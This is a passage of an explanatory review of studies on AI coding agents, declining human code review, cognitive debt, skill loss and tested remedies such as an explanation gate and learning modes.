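| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions issued to users) | 1.3 times |

The gain shrinks as the measure gets closer to something a user would notice. Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage of production combines what AI has made with human work, such as reviewing a change or preparing a release. The model's main parameter is the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily one input can replace the other. They estimate it at 0.25, which means that AI output is a poor replacement for the human work. A simplified version for a single stage, giving both inputs equal weight, is:

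output = (½ × AI input⁻³ + ½ × human input⁻³)^(−1/3)

If both inputs start at 1, output is 1. Doubling the AI input raises output to 1.21, and even an unlimited amount raises it only to 1.26, because the human input stays at 1. The equal weights are only for illustration, but the example shows why a huge increase in code can produce a modest increase in releases.

The estimates do not show what the human work consists of. Some of it may be waiting for approvals, and some may be reading code to understand it. A company that dropped the reading would probably release software faster, and the figures would count this as a productivity gain. So part of the gap between commits and releases may come from the time people spend understanding their own software.

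The measures at both ends of the table, lines of code and releases, can mislead, because agents can write many lines where a few would do and a release may contain one small fix or fifty features. Demirer and colleagues therefore also looked at four marketplaces for apps and other software, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps had generally risen since mid-2025, but their total use in the first three months after launch, judged by ratings or downloads, had not increased in any of the four. Many of the additional apps may be poor, or people may have no time for more apps. The marketplaces also leave out software that companies write for their own use, and a useful program of that kind might have only twenty users.

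Managers also find it hard to put a value on the code. Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, interviewed someone whose organisation had gone from about four million lines of AI-generated code a year to a projected fifteen million a month. The interviewee was sure the AI was doing something but could not say what the extra code was worth in pounds.

The critics are therefore right that the volume of code greatly exaggerates productivity. But 30% more releases is still a substantial increase, and at least some of it is probably real.

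### How much of the code people still read

Code review is the closest evidence in these records of whether people understand the code. Reviewers read a change partly to catch faults and partly to learn what is going into the program. At the company that He and colleagues studied, pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests reviewed by another person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

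Combining these shares with the growth in volume gives a rough idea of the change. For every 100 pull requests at the start, 39 received a human comment and 11 had no human review. By the end there were 310, of which about 65 received a comment and about 99 had no human review. Reviewers were therefore commenting on more changes than before, but the number with no human review had risen about ninefold. These figures are an imperfect guide to what anyone learned, because a reviewer may read a change carefully and approve it without comment, or may comment only to point out a typing error.

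*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined review in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and that share hardly changed after agents arrived. The share was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI. This gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very active people caused it.

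The review rate was lowest, at times below 30%, for contributors the study calls "fleet operators", a name that presumably refers to running many agents at once. But other people had reviewed only about half of these contributors' pull requests in early 2024, before agents were in use. People who already worked with little review may have been the most willing to hand their work to agents, so AI cannot explain the whole difference.

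One interviewee in Lyu and colleagues' study said reviewers fall behind because a week's changes, which used to contain a few hundred lines, now contain 10,000 or 20,000. "People have started to give up," the interviewee said. Another described a backlog of pull requests that colleagues had produced quickly and nobody had reviewed.

### Who the surveys and interviews reached

Three other studies drew on developers' accounts of working with code they may not understand. Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues analysed articles and blog posts by practitioners (*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, 2026). Bastos and Ribeiro interviewed newcomers to the profession in Brazil (*Verification-Conditioned Use*, 2026). Latif, Raihan and colleagues surveyed developers in Bangladesh and watched some of them work (*Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, 2026). Lyu and colleagues spoke to people who build coding agents,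 most of whom also use agents every day.

| Study | Participants or sources | How the researchers found them |
|---|---|---|
| Tavantzis and colleagues | 76 texts, 58 of them articles by individual practitioners | Searches for phrases such as "cognitive debt" and "lack of understanding", links from other texts, the researchers' own collections |
| Bastos and Ribeiro | 13 interns and junior developers | Personal contacts and LinkedIn |
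| Lyu and colleagues | 20 interviewees, 15 of them at large technology companies, and 80 survey respondents | Personal contacts, conferences, LinkedIn and referrals; a paid survey platform for 55 of the 80 |
| Latif and colleagues | 116 survey respondents, and 14 developers whom they watched and interviewed | Professional contacts, Facebook groups and forwarded invitations |

None of these is a random sample of developers. Selection bias is strongest in the analysis of published texts, because a search for "lack of understanding" finds texts by people who have noticed a lack of understanding. A developer who has delegated coding to AI for a year without trouble has little reason to write about it, and the search would probably miss the article if they did. Tavantzis and colleagues therefore do not report how often each complaint occurred.

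Their texts are also not independent of one another. The largest number appeared in March 2026, a month after the software researcher Margaret-Anne Storey, who co-wrote the study, published a blog post that popularised the term "cognitive debt". The researchers excluded texts that only restated the post, but a writer who has read it may still describe an old frustration in its terms.

Such accounts can establish that an experience occurs and suggest how it comes about, but they can't show how common it is or whether AI caused it. One writer in the collection says that an incident that would take ten minutes to fix for somebody who knew the system can become a four-hour investigation when nobody knows it. That is plausible, but teams had incidents like this long before AI, and Naur described the same problem in 1985.

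### Moving on without understanding

People who build agents often knew that they were putting off understanding the code. One told Lyu and colleagues, "I know there is a landmine in the AI-generated code", and added that they had no choice but to keep going. Another described running the code first and moving on if it worked, then later wanting to restructure it and having no idea where to begin. These developers accepted code they didn't understand because of a deadline, and were not really content with doing so.

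Many of the texts that Tavantzis and colleagues collected describe the opposite, a gap in understanding that nobody notices while the tests pass and the features ship. Both descriptions can be true of the same person. For example, the students in *(Im)Paired Programming* knew they had understood less but did not expect to have to extend their games.

In a survey in Bangladesh, 93.1% of respondents agreed that AI had solved a problem for them in a way they did not understand afterwards. A single occasion would justify agreeing, so the figure is less alarming than it sounds. In the same survey, 99.1% had at least once accepted generated code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. Most developers have probably found such bugs in code they wrote themselves, and two thirds of the Stack Overflow visitors in the 2017 survey had run into problems with code they reused.

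Only a quarter of respondents said they read every line of generated code thoroughly before running it. The share was 10% to 13% among those with up to seven years of programming experience and about half among those with eight or more. But the more experienced groups contained only 41 people in total, and experienced developers may also be more reluctant to admit that they skim.

Respondents who reported reading code more carefully also reported accepting faulty code less often (ρ = −0.53). Careful reading probably catches faults, but Latif and colleagues acknowledge that both answers may just reflect how conscientious a respondent is.

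Watching people work avoids some of these problems. Latif and colleagues asked 14 developers to build a small web application in 45 to 60 minutes with their own AI tools. Partway through, the researchers asked each developer to explain, fix or change part of it. Three people who had written the critical code themselves went straight to the right file, while three others could not find the relevant code. This matches the fault-finding experiment by Oertel and colleagues, in which people knew their own code best.

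Two more developers had typed almost nothing but were just as quick as those who had written the code by hand. Their teams gave the agent a shared file of instructions that made it organise every program in the same way, so the developers knew where to look. The experiments on single methods could not have shown this, because participants had only one place to look. This suggests that a team can keep some understanding of its code without writing it, at least of how a program is laid out, although developers who know where the payment code is may still not know why it works as it does.

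Latif and colleagues conclude that understanding was linked to authorship or shared conventions, not to seniority. Their evidence only weakly supports the claim about seniority, because all three participants who could not find the code were juniors, out of only five juniors in the group. Seniority may well have mattered too, but 14 participants are too few to separate its effect from that of authorship. The study does not report success or repair rates by seniority.

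### What newcomers say about themselves

The interns and junior developers in Brazil described a sensible rule of delegating to AI only what they could check. One said she used it only for things she already knew how to do, because otherwise she could not tell whether the result was right. But another had let AI write a business rule for a financial project without understanding it. The client noticed an error, and the team had to undo the work.

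If newcomers followed this rule consistently, delegation would do little damage to their learning, since they would be delegating only what they had already learned. The experiments give reason to doubt that people follow it consistently. In the German course that Lehmann and colleagues studied, students often asked AI for a solution before attempting the exercise. Those students were beginners whose code nobody was waiting for, and a junior developer who has to answer to a client may be more careful. But people also tend to describe their habits to interviewers as better than they usually are.

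One junior developer said that what AI teaches is "much more forgettable" than what one learns by making a mistake and having to look for the answer on Stack Overflow. In the Sydney experiment, students who used Google also remembered more of their code than those who used ChatGPT. Other interviewees valued having an explanation that fitted their own question, and one called AI a tutor. The interviews therefore include both sides of the dispute about Stack Overflow, but some of the people expressing these views had little experience of working without AI.

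In 12 of the 13 interviews, newcomers said they had stopped asking senior colleagues about syntax or which library to use, and now asked about design, business rules and project conventions. They may not have learned the syntax, but the change could still be an improvement. On Naur's view, newcomers need experienced colleagues to explain the reasons behind a program, while anyone can look up syntax.

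Nearly all 13 participants said that AI makes people dependent, and nearly all denied that it had happened to them. It seems likely that some were wrong about themselves, though the group may have been unusually careful, since they had agreed to be interviewed about their use of AI. Bastos and Ribeiro did not ask anyone to work without AI, so they cannot tell which participants were wrong.

In the experiments, developers judged their understanding of a particular program fairly well. Dependence on AI is probably harder to judge, because someone who always has the tool open never finds out how well they would work without it. One participant who admitted being dependent joked about being able to send a rocket to NASA with AI, and added, "But without it, no."

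### Whether experienced developers are losing skills

Most of these accounts concern cognitive debt or skill formation. Skill loss also recurs in the texts that Tavantzis and colleagues collected. In the survey in Bangladesh, 28.4% of respondents felt that their skills were eroding.

Such a feeling is hard to interpret. A developer who works without AI for an afternoon may feel slow compared with last week, when they had AI, rather than with their own unaided work three years ago. They may also have lost something that hardly matters, such as their memory of a function's exact name. And people who have lost a skill they never use may not have noticed. The company records that He and colleagues studied cover the same developers for up to 28 months, but they show only what those developers produced with the tools available to them, not whether anyone would have done worse without AI in 2026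 than in 2024.

The strongest evidence comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Newer equipment includes AI that highlights suspicious spots on the screen. Hospitals judge doctors partly by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop or die from bowel cancer later.

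Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that doctors in Poland performed without AI before and after it became available to them. According to a 2025 review, *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy*, the share of patients in whom doctors found adenomas during these colonoscopies fell from 28.4% to 22.1% (p = 0.006). Unlike the surveys of developers, this study measured how working professionals performed without AI both before and after they had access to it.

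It still does not establish that the doctors lost a skill. The researchers compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so something else may have changed between them. For example, doctors may have had less time per patient, or used AI for the patients who seemed most likely to have adenomas, leaving fewer to find in the other examinations. A comment published in 2026, *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, also advises caution in interpreting the result.

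Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have lost a habit rather than an ability. Someone used to a machine pointing things out may search the screen less actively once the machine is switched off, but might recover within days. The same may be true of the people in the experiments by Liu and colleagues who suddenly lost their AI assistant. Patients' adenomas are missed either way, but a hospital needs to know whether its doctors need retraining or only a reminder.

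Learning with AI may have a different effect. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective study of six doctors, found that those who had trained with AI later scored better on quality measures than those who had trained conventionally. Six doctors are too few to settle the question, but a tool could help beginners acquire a skill and still weaken it in people who already have it. A more recent prospective trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, examined both effects in doctors with different levels of experience, so the Polish study should not be treated as conclusive.

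Code review is the part of programming most like endoscopy. Both involve looking through a lot of normal material for the occasional fault, and an automated reviewer now often points out suspicious places in the code first. At the company with the doubled output, an automated reviewer was commenting on or approving most pull requests within about a year. If the Polish result also applies to code review, the company's developers may have become worse at spotting the faults that the automated reviewer misses. The company could test this by planting a few harmless faults every few months, switching off the automated reviewer for those changes, and counting how many its developers catch.

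## Trials and proposals for keeping understanding

If people understand less of the code they delegate to AI, one possible remedy is a tool that makes them stop and think before they use the code. Researchers have tested this idea in a handful of experiments, mostly with students. Software teams and teachers have suggested many other remedies, but hardly anyone has tested them.

### The explanation gate

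In *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts*, Sankaranarayanan (2026) tested a tool that blocks generated code until the user has explained it. The 78 participants were undergraduates and recent coding-bootcamp graduates who knew basic JavaScript but had no professional experience with React, a JavaScript library for building web pages. They had 90 minutes to build a course scheduler where students log in, pick courses and get a warning if two overlap.

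Sankaranarayanan randomly assigned 26 people to each of three groups. The first group wrote the program by hand with React's official documentation. The second used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and could add code from Claude 3.5 Sonnet with one click. The third had the same editor and model, plus a plugin that acted as the gate.

The plugin treated any insertion of at least two lines or 50 characters as probably AI-generated. It then covered the screen with a window that prompted the user to explain the code's causal logic and how the code handled "state updates" (changes to the data the page tracks). If users tried to get around the window by editing the file directly, the plugin reversed the edit.

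A second model, GPT-4o, graded each explanation from 1 to 5. Sankaranarayanan chose a model from a different company because models tend to give higher grades to output in their own style. An explanation that only restated the obvious, such as that clicking a button adds a course, scored 1. Naming one relevant part of the code scored 2. The pass mark was 3, for explaining how the parts work together and why. Users who failed received two or three guiding questions and tried again. On average, users met the gate 6.6 times and needed 2.4 attempts each time. In 62% of rejected attempts, they only repeated their prompt or the names of variables.

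Sankaranarayanan then switched off the AI for everyone, planted a fault in each program, and gave participants 30 minutes to repair it. The original code for enrolling in a course looked roughly like this:

```javascript
const res = await fetch("/enroll");
if (res.ok) { updateUI(); } else { rollback(); }
```

It sends a request to the server, waits for the reply, and then either shows the course or undoes the change. The faulty version doesn't wait or check:

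```javascript
const res = fetch("/enroll");
updateUI();
```

The page now shows the course even if the server has not saved it, and the course disappears when the user reloads the page.

| | By hand | Unrestricted AI | AI with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average building time | 88.4 minutes | 48.2 minutes | 64.6 minutes |
| Average score on 12 automated tests | 65.2% | 92.4% | 89.1% |
| People who repaired the fault | 18 of 26 (69.2%) | 6 of 26 (23.1%) | 16 of 26 (61.5%) |

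People with the gate built programs about as good as those built by people with unrestricted AI. They took 16 minutes longer but were far more likely to repair the fault. The difference in repair rates is unlikely to be due to chance, but with so few people the true difference could be anywhere from about 14 to 63 percentage points. It is less certain that the gate preserved as much understanding as coding by hand, because the data are compatible with a repair rate anywhere from 33 points lower than the hand coders' to 18 points higher.

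### How close the gate's question was to the fault

The gate's questions covered state updates, and the planted fault was in a state update. The fault also removed exactly the two things described in Sankaranarayanan's example explanations for the grading scale. The example that barely passes describes how `await` makes the app wait for the database before it updates the list of courses, and the example with the top score describes how the code undoes the change if the request fails.

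So people in the gate group may have rehearsed the answer while building the program. Of those who repaired the fault, 64% said the gate was the only reason they knew where to look. That could mean the gate had made them understand their program, or only that its question had pointed them to the fault.

A fairer test would plant the fault somewhere the gate's questions had not covered. For example, the scheduler also had to recognise overlapping courses, so the researcher could change that rule to make a class that ends at 11:00 clash with one that starts at 11:00. If explaining code builds a general understanding of the program, people who used the gate should be better at finding this fault too. The test could also include a group that waits as long as the gate's users but explains nothing, since Sankaranarayanan acknowledges that the interruption itself may have helped.

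The hand coders are also an imperfect benchmark. Sankaranarayanan reports that they had met only 42% of the requirements when time ran out, which is hard to reconcile with their average of 65.2% on the automated tests. They had less code to search and had spent longer with it, which should have made the repair easier. But Sankaranarayanan confirmed that enrolment had worked only for the two AI groups, so some hand coders may have been repairing a function they had never finished.

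Sankaranarayanan also calculates each group's "epistemic debt" by subtracting the percentage of people who repaired the fault from the group's average score on the automated tests. The result is 69.3 points for unrestricted AI, 27.6 for the gate and −4.0 for coding by hand. These numbers mean little, because how much of a program works and how many people can fix one fault are different quantities. If the hand coders had been given more time and had reached 92.4% on the tests with the same repair rate, their debt would have risen to 23.2, although they would have understood no less. An easier fault would have lowered every group's debt without anyone understanding more.

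In this trial, the six people who repaired the fault after using unrestricted AI had asked it for an explanation 4.2 times on average, compared with 0.4 times for those who failed. They chose to work that way, just as people in the Trio experiment chose their patterns of use, so they may simply have been better programmers. That objection doesn't apply to the comparison between the gate and unrestricted AI, because people were randomly assigned to one or the other. The gate therefore probably helped people repair this fault, but we don't know whether it would help with others.

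### Puzzles, tracing and step-by-step questions

Kazemitabaar, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code*, compared seven ways to make learners engage with generated code. They divided 82 students from a course on data structures into eight groups with similar scores on an earlier test. A control group received the code and an explanation immediately. Each of the others had to do one of the following:

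- type over the code line by line
- put scrambled lines in order
- find errors that the AI had inserted
- turn an outline of the solution into code
- answer questions about parts of the code
- trace the code and predict the values of variables
- say what the next step should be before seeing its code, a technique called Lead-and-Reveal

After four such tasks, the students wrote two similar programs without AI. The Lead-and-Reveal group averaged 58.3 points and the control group 31.5, but with ten or eleven people per group, even this gap was not statistically significant (p = 0.058, before correcting for seven comparisons). The groups that reordered lines or traced the code each averaged 54.1. Several techniques mostly annoyed the students. Those who typed over the code averaged about 17 minutes per task, compared with ten for the control group, and one called it "extremely annoying". Students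 who had to find inserted errors were the most frustrated, and over half of them said the errors confused them. Inserted errors may therefore be more useful for testing understanding than for building it.

The researchers improved the two techniques they considered most promising and tried them on 42 other students, each of whom used both techniques and the control version. Students then had to fill in missing lines of code without AI. This time Lead-and-Reveal came last, with an average of 55.0 points, compared with 57.6 for the control version and 64.3 for tracing and explaining the code. These differences could also be due to chance (p = 0.150). But both techniques clearly took longer than the control version. Students spent roughly eight minutes on the control version, 14 on Lead-and-Reveal and 21 on tracing.

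Kazemitabaar and colleagues also emphasise their finding that Lead-and-Reveal helped students judge their own ability, but the evidence is weak. Students' confidence correlated with their later scores at 0.26 after Lead-and-Reveal and 0.16 after the control version. The researchers do not report a test of whether these correlations differed, and a gap this small could easily be chance. A correlation also can't show whether students overestimate themselves.

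These trials found no reliable effect on performance, which makes them harder to interpret than the gate trial. Their test was more demanding, because students had to apply an idea to a new task, while the gate's users had to restore a few lines of their own program. Perhaps explaining code helps people remember that particular code, but learning to write similar code takes much more practice.

### Tutors that withhold the answer

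A chat assistant can withhold the whole solution, as CodeHelp and CodeAid do for programming students. CodeAid gives an outline in pseudocode, or marks a faulty line and suggests a fix that the student has to apply. CodeTailor scrambles the lines of the solution for the student to reorder. Kazemitabaar and colleagues report that CodeTailor's developers found students learned more from it than from seeing the generated code directly.

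The best-known evidence comes from school mathematics. Bastani and colleagues studied nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. Some had ordinary access to GPT-4, some had a version limited to hints that teachers had designed, and the rest had no AI. When the researchers took the AI away, students who had used the ordinary version did worse than those who had never had AI, but students who had used the limited version did not. This suggests that the limits prevented harm, but it does not show that they made students better at mathematics than they would have been without AI.

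Contractor and Reyes collected four experiments that succeeded in steering people towards more active use, and these also suggest that a tool's design can improve learning. But students may still look for the shortest way to finish. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (Mahmoud, 2026) cites a 12-week study in which 52 students sent a programming assistant more than 2,500 questions. Most wanted immediate help with an assignment, and fewer tried to understand the underlying concepts.

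A tool can also leave the finished code unchanged and ask questions about it afterwards. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) mentions Jask, which generates questions about a learner's own Java code, and *(Im)Paired Programming* generated similar questions to measure comprehension. It is unclear how much students learn from answering them. Kazemitabaar and colleagues tried this as one of seven techniques, and students said it made them think harder. However, one complained that it helped them understand only "little bits" of the code, and another that it asked about lines whose purpose was obvious.

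### Learning modes in commercial products

AI companies now offer settings meant to teach instead of just answering. ChatGPT's study mode and the Guided Learning feature in Google's Gemini take users through a problem in steps and check their understanding along the way. OpenAI built study mode by giving its model special written instructions. Anthropic's *Output styles* describes a similar setting, the Learning style, for the coding agent Claude Code. The agent writes the routine code but leaves a few lines for the user wherever the program needs a real design decision, and marks the place with a comment.

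In the shipping example, an agent working this way might add the column and prompt the developer to write the rule for orders without a recorded weight. The developer would have to think about e-books but wouldn't need to look up pandas functions. This division of labour seems sensible, but it depends on the agent identifying which decisions matter. If the agent treats a blank weight as missing data, it may never prompt the developer for a rule.

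OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) reports a randomised trial of study mode with more than 300 college students preparing for exams. Some could use one of two versions of study mode for sessions of about 40 minutes, and the others used Google Search, YouTube and similar resources without AI. In microeconomics, students with study mode scored about 15% higher in relative terms (for example, 69 points instead of 60). In neuroscience, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, and technical problems had cut into some students' time with study mode.

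These are early results from a company testing its own product. They suggest that studying with AI can be better than studying with a search engine, as Contractor and Reyes also found with ordinary ChatGPT. But no group in OpenAI's study used ordinary ChatGPT, so the study can't show whether the special instructions made any difference. OpenAI has since begun a much larger study that will follow nearly 20,000 students in Estonia over several months.

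In another trial, 165 pupils in Britain received help with mathematics from pre-written hints or in a one-to-one chat with either a human tutor or Google's LearnLM model, supervised by a tutor. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) concluded that supervised AI tutoring can work well. But a developer using a learning mode has no tutor to check the model's answers.

Other assessments have been less favourable. *TeachLM* (2025) describes dozens of informal test conversations with the learning modes of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The testers called the modes' teaching ability rudimentary, partly because the models gave away answers and handled confusion poorly. However, the testers were developing a rival approach to teaching with AI, and the models they tried are now old. *Towards AI Agents for Course Instruction in Higher Education* (2025) noted that nobody had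 yet systematically evaluated such modes in live classrooms.

Neither randomised trial involved programming, let alone the use of a coding agent at work. Learning modes are also optional, and better models will not change that. Someone who switches one on already wants to learn, and developers who tend to delegate without reading the code are perhaps the least likely to use one.

### Untested proposals for software teams

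Ginac divides remedies into those that build understanding and those that only limit the damage when nobody understands the code. The distinction is useful because a company can adopt many safeguards without anyone learning anything. Ginac's example is Amazon, which tightened its procedures after service failures in late 2025 and early 2026, though it denied that AI-written code had caused them. Amazon blamed one failure on misconfigured access controls and began requiring a second person's review for access to live systems. In another, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool drew from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon corrected the wiki. Both steps were reasonable, but neither showed whether Amazon's engineers understood the systems that had failed.

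The proposals in the table come from Ginac and from the articles that Tavantzis and colleagues collected.

| Proposal | What developers would do | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension check | Explain a change, how it could fail and why they chose this approach before it becomes part of the program | Build understanding |
| Work without AI | Make changes to an unfamiliar system by hand before using AI on it | Build understanding |
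| Written reasons | Record what a change is for, the alternatives and the known problems | Preserve understanding for others |
| Smaller changes | Generate no more than they can review in one sitting | Make understanding easier |
| General rules as tests | State what must always be true and let a program search for exceptions | Limit damage |
| Dependency audit | Check all the outside software that a change brings in | Limit damage |

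Comprehension checks have the most experimental support, since the explanation gate is one. Some practitioners have already set up agents that quiz developers about generated code and refuse to save a change until the developers can explain it. But the trial involved novices, and Sankaranarayanan warns that such a gate may be only an obstacle for experts. A later version might ask for less as the user's skill grows. A more basic problem is that a developer at work could have another AI system write the explanation, and the grading model might pass it even if the developer hasn't read the code.

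Smaller changes should be easier to read, but they don't reduce the total amount of reading. At the company that doubled its output, the typical pull request was still small, but reviewers could not keep up with the number of them. A team that split large changes into small ones without slowing down would give its reviewers even more pull requests. The rule that developers generate only what they can review in one sitting would help more, because it limits how much code each developer produces.

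The experiments found that the reasons behind code are especially hard to recover, and writing them down addresses this. A note could help the next developer, but only if someone had a reason for the choice. If an agent made the choice, it can also write a plausible reason afterwards, and the note may then record a decision that no human considered. Tavantzis and colleagues quote a writer who calls generated explanations a useful starting point but no substitute for the team "deciding what it believes".

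Ginac's version of working without AI applies to each system separately, so even a programmer with 20 years' experience would have to start without AI when joining a new team. Developers who already know a system would have to work out its riskiest changes themselves instead of just reviewing them. In Ginac's example, this might have alerted the engineer that her protection against duplicate charges no longer worked. Ginac admits that it would also take much longer, and nobody has measured whether it prevents enough failures to be worth the time.

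Testing general rules requires less understanding of the code. For the online shop, one rule could be that an e-book never has a shipping charge, and a program could try thousands of orders to look for an exception. This would catch the fault even if nobody had read the code, but somebody would need to know the shop well enough to think of the rule. Ginac also suggests asking the person responsible for a risky change what the change would do in a particular failure, such as a payment request that times out. This would limit damage and show whether the person understands the change.

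### Proposals for teaching

Teachers can no longer infer much from a student's working program. Mahmoud therefore recommends collecting other evidence, such as oral explanations, tests that students design, live debugging and delayed change requests. In a delayed change request, students have to change their program under new conditions weeks after handing it in. This resembles the extension task in *(Im)Paired Programming*, but the longer delay also tests whether their understanding has lasted. Mahmoud would also keep some exercises free of AI, because students need some skill of their own to judge what it produces.

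*Beyond the Prompt* distinguishes between a coherent account of how someone developed a program and a correct explanation of the program itself. A student might clearly describe planning the work, prompting an agent and testing the result, yet be wrong about what the code does. Oral examiners therefore need to ask about the code itself and check the answers against what the student submitted, which takes preparation. At ten minutes per student, examining a class of 200 would take more than 33 hours, not counting preparation. Mahmoud notes that there is no reliable estimate of how much extra work such changes would create for teachers.

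Researchers avoid announcing a comprehension test because people study harder for it. That effect is useful to teachers, because students who expect to be questioned may read generated code more carefully. But an announcement may not be enough, since it did not protect people's memory in the second offloading experiment.

Teachers could also have students practise by modifying generated programs, as in the seven-session Python course. The researchers did not test this exercise separately, so it may not explain why using AI did so little harm there. Qiao and colleagues point out that students tend to prefer an assistant's explanations to their own because they lack the skill to write better ones. Under the self-explanation theory, that would be a reason to make them practise writing explanations.

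### How people tried to make copying safer

The remedies for copying from Stack Overflow were mostly safeguards. One was to credit the source, so that later developers could find corrections and comments there, but programmers didn't credit most of the code they copied.

In 2019, Felix Fischer and other researchers proposed security nudges for Stack Overflow, such as a warning about an insecure snippet and a link to a safer one. This improved on relying on readers' comments, which had not visibly stopped insecure code from spreading, according to the 2017 study of Android apps. Like the explanation gate, a nudge appears when someone is about to copy the code, but it requires much less of them because they can choose the safer snippet without learning why the other one is dangerous.

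For security, that may be enough. People who copy encryption code need it to be safe far more often than they need to know how it works, and an AI system can improve on the nudge by writing the safer version itself. Attribution is harder to apply to AI-generated code, because a generated snippet usually has no source page that somebody will later correct. A team can keep the prompt and the reasons for a change instead, but these record what the developer wanted at the time, so nobody will learn from them about a fault discovered later.

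### Whether anyone would put up with it

At first, 72% of the people who used the explanation gate found it annoying or called it an obstacle. Kazemitabaar and colleagues cite earlier research in which making people justify accepting or rejecting an AI's advice reduced overreliance but made them like the system less. *(Im)Paired Programming* proposes that agents discourage low-effort requests, such as requirements pasted straight from the task. A company that built such an agent might lose customers to one that did not, because even the students who knew they had understood less preferred the faster tool.

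The gate trial allows a rough estimate of when the extra time would be worth it:

cost of a failed repair needed to break even = extra building time ÷ increase in the repair rate

Building took 16.4 minutes longer with the gate, and the share of people who could repair the fault rose by 38.5 percentage points. That is about 43 extra minutes of building for each additional person who could repair it (16.4 / 0.385). If every program later had one such fault and its developer had to repair it without AI, the gate would be worthwhile as long as a failed repair caused a loss equivalent to more than 43 minutes of work. If only one program in ten had such a fault, the loss would have to be about seven hours. A failure in most small scripts would cause less loss than that, but a failure in a payment system could cause more. The estimate probably overstates the gate's benefit, because the gate's question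 was so close to the fault and coding agents can now make many such repairs themselves.

The gate's users spent about two minutes on each encounter. Developers at the company that doubled its output open an average of 44 pull requests a month, so passing the gate once for each would take a developer about an hour and a half a month. Explaining a change to a large system would take longer than explaining part of a student project, but even several times that total would be a small share of working time. A manager who counts pull requests would still see only the delay, since no record shows which faults a developer could have repaired. The company could limit the gate to changes that affect payments or customer data, where the harm from a failed repair is most likely to outweigh the time spent explaining.
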